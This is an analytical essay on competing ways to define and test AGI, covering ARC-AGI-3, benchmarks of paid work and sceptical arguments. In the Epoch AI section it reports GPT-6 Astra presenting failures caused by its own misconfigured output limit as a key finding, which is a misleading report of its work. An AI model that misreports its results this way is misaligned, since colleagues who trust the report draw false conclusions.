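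The view that every mental ability must reach human level is less convincing when a machine passes the tests. Psychologists can predict a good deal about a person from a few short tests because decades of research link the scores to performance at school and work. Nobody has done that research for machines, and the DeepMind team agrees that it is needed. Until then, a list of human abilities is more useful as a checklist of what to test than as a measure of how much intelligence a system has. Examiners should also present each task in more than one format, so that trouble with pictures isn't mistaken for poor memory.

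Another advantage of a list based on people is that a company can't quietly drop the abilities its model lacks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of the five kinds of definition considered, the one based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric definition, because "many" tasks can leave out memory.

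## The view that the test is learning unfamiliar tasks

A mathematics score measures what a system can do now, but not how much preparation it needed. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks the preparation matters more. In his view, an intelligent system picks up new skills from little experience, so a test should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers could prepare for.

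### Why skill is not enough

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also help with learning other things. A strong chess program need not have those abilities, because its developers could have written the skill in as rules or trained the program on millions of games. Chollet (2019) says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a program as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

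When a machine masters something that seemed to need intelligence, critics tend to decide that it didn't need intelligence after all, and AI researchers accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence may belong to the people who built the program. No single skill can show that the program has intelligence of its own, so a test would have to measure how well it learns many different skills.

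He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. The measure accounts for how far the tasks differ from anything the system has met, what it knew at the start (its "priors") and how much experience it needed. Suppose two apprentices both learn to bake a good loaf in a week, but one had already spent ten years making pastry. The other is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, having reached the same skill with less prior knowledge.

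*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that it is all there is to intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still decide hard cases better than any of her colleagues. Chen and his co-authors would give her full credit, because they don't count slow learning against a skill.

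Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a machine is only needed for a fixed task. A company that needs its invoices sorted has no reason to care how the machine learned to sort them. But people also have to cope with situations nobody planned for, and a machine with only ready-made skills would not be able to.

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a foundation that bases its definition of AGI on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". No finite test can cover every skill, so the foundation looks for things that ordinary people learn easily and machines don't, and builds a new benchmark when machines catch up.

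### A game without instructions

The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By early 2026 the best models had become good at these puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation suspected that they had been trained on huge numbers of similar ones.

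ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, which the foundation describes in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a key, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall or bump into each other. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level at the first attempt.

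In the game labelled cd82, which has six levels, the player has a container, some paint and a target pattern. A newcomer might press a few keys and notice that one turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player then has to guess that the aim is to reproduce the target. After that, the player can plan, turning the container to the correct side before dipping it.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how two models from spring 2026 went wrong on the game cd82. By its sixth move, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered what turned the container and what applied the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for other games, including simulations of falling sand.

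A model could also win a level without understanding it. In another game, ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus didn't discover this because it kept relying on its false theory. This is a good reason to have several levels, since a lucky guess is unlikely to work on all of them.

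### Scoring by the number of moves

A machine that tries every key in every position may eventually win, but it hasn't learned much from each move. The scoring therefore compares the number of moves the machine needs, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, taken from people playing the game for the first time. The score for a level is

S = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 10 moves and the machine takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1. Squaring that gives 0.01, so the machine scores 1% on the level. A machine that takes 20 moves scores 25%, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. The foundation allows a small bonus for beating the baseline but caps it, so that one lucky shortcut can't inflate the result. To save money, it also stops official runs at about five times the baseline. In an official run, the machine in the first example would be stopped after about 50 moves and score nothing.

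Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine earlier discoveries. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A machine that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores about 7% on that game. The final score is the average over all games.

A move counts only if it does something in the game, so the machine can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The cost of a run doesn't affect the score either. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

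A larger omission is that the benchmark counts only experience within the game, whereas Chollet's definition also counts prior knowledge and earlier experience. A model that had practised on a million similar games could learn the next one in very few moves, much as the pastry cook could learn bread. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by keeping 110 of the games private and making them unlike the 25 public ones. That makes solutions hard to memorise, but it doesn't measure how much training a model has had. Comparing models with people isn't simple either, since adults have decades of experience with objects and games.

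### The results in 2026

Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within eight months:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness using the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

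Opus 4.6 had the highest score ARC Prize published for the March models, all of which scored below 1%. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, while its users were complaining of faults. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the model needed the special setup to reach that score.

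With the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to another of his reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable therefore leads on the standard harness, although headlines about a perfect score would suggest that OpenAI's model was ahead.

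In the September result, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, with OpenAI's memory features switched on. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. The foundation now thinks that once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

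Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where things were, what each click did and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for guards on patrol, and checked its predictions against what it saw. That looks much more like learning the rules than like trying keys until something works. But the human testers had no programming tools, so that experiment isn't a fair comparison with them.

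### Why the two harnesses gave such different scores

The standard harness carries only the model's visible reply from one move to the next and discards any hidden reasoning behind it. Recording useful information in the reply helps, but the model has to predict what will matter later.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning as well. When the record grows too long, it condenses earlier material so that the model can continue, a process called compaction. Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% without them at maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used half as many tokens with the adapter.

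One odd result fits this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5% with it set to "low". With reasoning off, it may have done more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much the same result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Retaining reasoning and enabling compaction tripled the model's scores. In July, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, the paint game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

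OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. Many people then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

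### Whether the model or the whole system takes the test

Chollet objects to harnesses that contain somebody else's solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports his argument that ordinary people can solve these games without coaching, so a true AGI shouldn't need coaching either. ARC Prize had evidence that coaching doesn't generalise. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but its score on another stayed at zero.

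The annual ARC Prize competition also shows how much good preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open-source model on one graphics card without internet access. That score is higher than either Astra model's with the standard harness, though the conditions were different. It does not show that the smaller model is more intelligent than Astra. Frieder credits many separate choices in design and training, so much of the intelligence behind the result was his.

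Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind nevertheless argue for testing the whole system. They point out that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and that outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the parts around it. Even if they could, testing the model alone wouldn't tell them how the product behaves when people use it. The human brain also has specialised parts that work together, and tests of human intelligence aren't expected to isolate one of them.

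They admit that if the system is the test-taker, a model becomes more intelligent whenever somebody gives it a better harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

For ARC-AGI-3, that last condition favours the adapter, which keeps a model's train of thought from one move to the next. Human players already have this kind of memory, and a test that erased it after every move would be a poor measure of their ability to learn. A harness with strategies for the games, however, gives the model something that human players had to work out for themselves. It therefore seems right to test the whole system, provided that its developers built it for general use and didn't fit it to the test.

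ARC Prize has not gone quite that far, and still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which has the advantage of treating every company's model alike. It now publishes both scores, labelled separately.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but did not call Astra an AGI. This was consistent with what the foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

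It follows from the definition that a machine is not an AGI if it can't learn these games and ordinary people can. Learning them would show only that this particular gap has closed. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a few possible actions, and they behave the same way every time, whereas running a school kitchen has none of these features.

Aguilera Briones puts the objection more sharply, warning that tests of this kind may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of Astra's release. He was impressed by the symbolic models Astra built of the games, but said the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

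### Transfer beyond the games

Each new level of an ARC-AGI-3 game alters a problem the player has just solved, so the benchmark does test transfer between closely related problems. Opus 4.7 was poor at this. In the game ar25, it recognized at once that objects moved in mirror image, and it cleared the first level. On the second, it found that the line of reflection could move, but was then misled by rules it had made up. Astra could hardly have scored 99.9% without applying what it learned on earlier levels, since the later levels carry the most weight.

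The evidence on longer distances is more mixed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the commercial game Pokémon FireRed, which requires many hours of exploration and planning. But players have been writing guides to that game for two decades, and the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Success at a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn an unknown one. Turn Bench used newly written games, but Claude Haiku is a small model, so its failure there is weak evidence about Astra.

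Mathematics provides stronger evidence. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The problem was open, so the model couldn't have recalled the answer from its training data. But a model may still need to train on years' worth of related mathematics to find such a proof. In *ARC-AGI-3*, written before Astra, the foundation argued that reasoning models succeed where they have plenty of knowledge of a field and an exact way to check their answers. A proof meets both conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether Astra could learn a task that meets neither, such as calming an angry customer in an unfamiliar trade.

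### Learning that lasts

All the learning in ARC-AGI-3 happens within a single game. The model's weights don't change while it plays, and it keeps what it discovers in its context or its notes. Frieder's agents, for instance, save confirmed rules and failed guesses in files, so these remain available when the context window fills up. Within the game, this is real learning, because the player acts better on move 100 than on move 1.

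People usually expect learning to last longer than one game. Burnell and colleagues say that many current systems learn only during training or within their context, and that a robust system would also have to retain new knowledge and skills over time. They distinguish failures of learning, where a system never takes in the new information, from failures of memory, where it takes the information in but later loses it.

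An examiner could test whether learning lasts by bringing the machine back a week later, in a new session, to play a game that shares some rules with the old one. If it needed far fewer moves than a machine that had never played the old game, it would have retained something, either in its weights or in a file. The published ARC-AGI-3 scores don't include this comparison. A system could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still score zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did when Hendrycks and his co-authors assessed it.

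A machine that learns a new game faster than people do may still be unable to learn a trade, which matters for ARC Prize's own definition of AGI. Most people who finished one of ARC Prize's games did so in under 20 minutes, but many of the skills that people can acquire, such as speaking Portuguese or nursing, take months or years of building on earlier learning.

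## The view that the test is doing people's work

Some researchers think paid work, such as nursing, is the fairest measure of a machine because nobody designed it with machines in mind. The designer of a benchmark chooses the tasks and may favour ones that happen to be easy or hard for machines, whereas clients pay for tax returns and floor plans because they need them. Paid work also comes with a standard, since a client either accepts the floor plan or sends it back.

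### From the employment test to the call centre

Nilsson proposed the "employment test" in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's game. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure the field's progress. He argued for building general systems that start with a basic set of abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do, rather than writing a separate program for every job.

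OpenAI's charter sets a similar standard by requiring an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", which excludes a tool that needs constant supervision, as GPT-5.6 did when it moved Halperin's playlists. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a machine only as good as people would not meet the charter's standard.

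"Most" is harder to pin down. In a town whose only workers are 60 cleaners earning $30,000 a year each and ten surgeons earning $300,000 each, a machine that could do only the surgeons' work would cover one job in seven but more than 60% of the wages. That is "most" of the town's valuable work if one counts pay but not if one counts people, and the charter's wording allows either measure. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, although the main studies do.

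Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, has proposed a test closer to a real job. The candidate in his Turing-AGI Test is either a machine or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

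Because the judge chooses the job, developers can't train a model on the answers, and the training period shows whether the machine can learn. But two judges might choose jobs of very different difficulty, and one job is a small sample, so a convincing result would need many judges and many jobs. Nobody seems to have published such a result. The large studies so far use separate pieces of work instead of whole jobs because they are easier to collect and compare.

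### Three benchmarks made from real work

GDPval, named after gross domestic product, is OpenAI's benchmark of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. OpenAI has released 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better.

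When GDPval came out in 2025, the best models were approaching the experts' level. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, meaning that graders found its work at least as good as the professional's about half the time. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd, given how Brockman was presenting the model.

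It is also hard to know whether the tasks represent the occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director may mostly manage activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre may spend far more time on schedules and paperwork.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in *Remote Labor Index*, for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, which the researchers collected from freelancers on the website Upwork, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects cover 23 fields, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The researchers left out physical labour, work that requires talking to the client, and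 work whose results take a long time to appear.

Three trained evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether the machine's work meets the client's brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Nobody seems to have published a result for Astra.

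In the early tests, Scale Labs found amateurish work in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Some later failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen.

The third benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), covers more occupations. It has more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work, and over 250 industry experts helped develop the tasks. An agent may have to lay out a circuit board, find out why a payment system is failing or calculate legal fees from a billing register. A program checks the result against a hidden reference.

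In June 2026, agents fully completed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average. Results are much higher on the 122 public tasks of a newer version, though not all of those tasks are from the hardest group. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%.

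### Why similar systems get such different figures

A reader could use these benchmarks to argue that machines can do most professional work or almost none of it. The figures vary widely even for the same model:

| Model | Benchmark | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's | Parity |
| GPT-5.2 | Remote Labor Index | Projects a reasonable client would accept | 2.5% |
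| GPT-5.5 | Remote Labor Index | The same, with human evaluators | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Remote Labor Index | The same, with an automated judge | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks fully completed | 42.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Average score, with partial credit | 73.1% |

GPT-5.2's two results probably differ mostly because the tasks differ. The pass marks are fairly similar, since people in both studies compare the machine's product with a professional's. But GDPval tasks usually call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides, whereas an RLI project may call for an animated advertisement that matches a voiceover, or drawings that show the same house from every side. Models of that period were much better at writing than at using design software.

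Partial credit explains the difference between Astra's two results. If an agent places every component on a circuit board correctly but leaves one connection broken, it can earn most of the points for a board that doesn't work. Partial credit helps researchers see whether models are improving, but full completion matters more to an employer who wants to leave the task to a machine.

The choice of grader can matter as much. A program gives clear, repeatable verdicts, but *Work Agents* (2026) points out that these cover only the requirements somebody wrote into the test. A human expert can also notice that an engagement ring looks clumsy, but is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety therefore tried an AI judge, tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. It accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to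 open and inspect the 3D model, so a judge that is bad with design software will miss the same faults as the AI that did the work. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress.

The test conditions also changed. The first RLI agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed each agent up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from these changes rather than from better models. A new selection of tasks can also change a score. Using OpenAI's Codex harness both times, Astra fully completed 34.2% of the 147 tasks on the earlier leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 42.6% on the newer one.

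### Epoch AI's test of its own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office. Epoch graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and none of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

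For example, an earlier round in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

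In *We tried to automate Epoch*, graders scored the models' work against a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against concluding that the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

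In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the other sections were. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

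The November models had similar trouble with judgement. In research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That could be a serious handicap, because a worker who can't tell which draft is better has little chance of improving one alone. The models did best at data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not the level Epoch expects of its staff.

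No model met the standard on any task, but this finding is narrower than it sounds. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once machines can do them will tend to keep the ones machines fail. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample of the world's work, and many capable adults couldn't do them to Epoch's standard either.

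Human employees usually get comments from colleagues too, but feedback doesn't always make a draft good enough. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. Opus 4.5 is much older than Fable 5.2, and repeating the exercise with the newer model would show how close feedback can bring its draft to an acceptable article.

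### When a list of tasks is not a job

Ho's article also raises a general objection to testing work task by task. Benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to grade quickly, and much of a real job isn't. When a machine takes over one task, the worker often turns to another that had been less noticeable. For instance, Epoch's staff prepare questions before they record a podcast. If Claude wrote better questions, they would still need to understand the answers and think of good follow-ups while the guest was talking. Ho expects these bottlenecks to shift a long way before a machine can do his whole job.

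Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, avoids part of the problem with a narrower definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he counts a system as an AGI if it can match most experts across most of the mental work that people do on computers. He considers Fable 5.2 almost an AGI in this sense, with some important gaps. But he says that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

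This objection is a good reason not to infer from high task scores that a machine could do a job. Low scores are easier to interpret, because a machine that can't reconcile accounts can't do the job of an accountant's assistant, however well it behaves in meetings. A machine that passes the separate tasks could then take a test like Ng's, or even fill a whole post for several months. Such a trial would include instructions that change halfway through and colleagues who forget to mention something important.

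### Whether valuable work stays the same

"Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Machines took over that work, and hardly anyone is now paid to do it. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people currently earn a living from, work stops counting once machines take it over. Machines could then keep taking over jobs without ever doing "most" economically valuable work, because people would keep moving into work that machines can't do.

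The simplest remedy is to fix the list at a certain date. *Agents' Last Exam*, for example, uses the US government's 2018 classification of occupations. An old list would gradually become less representative of the economy, but it would at least let people compare a machine in 2030 with one in 2026 on the same jobs.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject this approach in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven, so anyone tracking the leading models should test them where they matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits industries such as government and real estate. That is sensible for an investor, but a test of generality shouldn't leave out ordinary work because an expensive model isn't worth using for it.

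### Whether anyone would hire the machine

Counting the jobs that machines take could understate what they can do, because employers may keep people for reasons that have little to do with ability. A law may require a qualified person to sign a prescription, or the machine may cost too much. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. TechRepublic reports that Brockman thinks the price per completed task matters more than the price per token, since a cheap model may need dozens of attempts and human corrections.

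Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on the RLI wouldn't necessarily save a client money. If the client spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, before paying anyone to find the acceptable ones. The professionals charged an average of $633 per project. The $150 is an upper limit, so the true cost may be lower.

Defenders of work tests can reply that these are facts about hiring rather than ability. A surgeon who moves to a country where she has no licence is as skilled as before. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks the ability. Rapid adoption doesn't prove ability either, since a company may use a poor chatbot because it is cheap. GDPval and the RLI avoid this problem because their graders look at the finished work, whether or not anyone would be allowed to buy it.

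### Narrow machines that earn a lot

The machine that replaced the town's surgeons would earn most of the wages but could not clean a floor or write a letter. Like the billions the iPhone has earned, those wages would not show general intelligence. Pay is also an incomplete measure of intelligence because people use theirs for much that is unpaid, such as working out why a baby is crying.

Counting jobs instead of wages helps, but a company could still write one program for each occupation and put them all behind a single interface. The collection might do well on Nilsson's count, though he wanted a system that would learn its jobs rather than have them all built in. Ng's test could distinguish the two if the judge chose a job after the developers had finished their work and gave the machine a few days' training. A general system would have a chance to learn the job, but the collection would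 fail if nobody had written a program for it.

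## The view that no single threshold is worth testing for

Learning tests and job tests are rival ways to find out whether a machine has reached a level that matters. Some researchers doubt that any such level exists, because of how AI affects the world, what human ability is like, or what "general" means.

### No sudden change in the world

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody who watched the first bomb explode could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb helped to end a war within weeks. They expect that people won't be able to tell when a company has built AGI, and that nothing much will happen straight away.

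Their main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. An AI that can keep accounts changes little until somebody turns it into a product, firms reorganise around it, staff learn to use it and the law allows it. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no level of ability at which people must lose control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability (how well it solves the tasks it gets) from its power (what people let it do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments). But the two don't seem fully separable, because a more capable model can do more with the same access, just as a burglar can do much more with a bunch of keys than a toddler can. Giving every new model the same access therefore doesn't keep its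 power constant.

They also argue that whether AI meets a definition of AGI based on outperforming people at most valuable work depends on the world as well as on the machine. An AI can't outperform medical researchers, for example, if nobody lets it run trials on patients. Definitions based on a machine's inner workings are hard to check, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that do well on the benchmark but may be little use elsewhere. They imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and run code. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. It might meet several definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn a new skill from experience.

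These are good reasons not to expect AGI to arrive on one dramatic day, but weaker reasons not to test for it, because a change in ability can be real without having sudden effects. A teacher has good reason to check whether a child can read, even though the town hardly changes on the day the child learns.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for the possibility that AI systems will one day speed up AI research without limit by improving their own successors. This could have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They note that it might happen well before AGI or long after it. But an early warning system needs a threshold for raising the alarm, so they seem to object to AGI as a threshold more than to thresholds in general.

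### People are specialists too

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, think generality is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people very good at walking and seeing, which hardly feel like skills, but not at chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but programs that aren't especially hard to write can beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards.

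They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across every possible problem. A method does well on some problems by making assumptions that hurt it on others. Limited resources also favour specialists. The program AlphaFold became excellent at predicting protein shapes because its developers concentrated on that one task. The group doubts that a single system built to predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

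Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems, but most of those problems have no pattern to learn, like predicting the tosses of a fair coin. We can therefore infer little from it about whether one system could handle law, cookery and carpentry. Most definitions of AGI only require roughly human breadth. "General" may be a poor name for that, but people can still ask whether a machine has it, just as they can ask whether someone matches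 a decathlete in all ten events even though she can't play every sport.

The group proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which they would measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view, except that they reject his use of people as the benchmark. But they define it as being able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. That definition is itself a threshold, higher than the one in most definitions of AGI, and nobody could check whether a system meets it without measuring people. They also don't specify what makes a task useful, so an examiner would have to decide that before testing.

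### General at what?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system "general" is like calling a town "far away" without saying from where. The claim is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a range of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and how much time, computing power and outside help the system may use.

Majumdar then defines AGI relative to those choices, with nine conditions that include learning within a task, transfer and coping with small changes. The condition for breadth is

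P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark for a task and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. If δ is 5%, a system that draws tasks at random from the chosen mix must pass at least 95% of the time.

So far this is sensible. The paper's later proofs are meant to show that any such verdict is fragile and that nobody can certify it, but they establish much less.

Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks by comparing two mixes that contain one task each. The system does the first task well and the second badly. Nobody would call either mix general, and the proof does not show whether two broad and reasonable mixes would ever give different verdicts.

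The paper's summary also states that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can overturn a verdict, but the theorem only covers changes larger than δ. Suppose a system fails 1% of tasks and is allowed to fail 5%. If someone replaces 3% of the mix with tasks it can't do, it fails about 4% and still passes. A tiny change can overturn the verdict only if the system was already close to failing, as in any exam. A related proof that no system can withstand every kind of small change to its tasks works only if the examiner allows no failures.

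Another theorem compares a system's average score on *n* practice tasks with the average it would get on new tasks from the same mix. The expected gap is at most

√(2*I* / *n*)

where *I* measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised on. A smaller *I* means a smaller gap, which makes practice scores a better guide to new tasks. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion, that a small *I* makes the observed gains unreliable.

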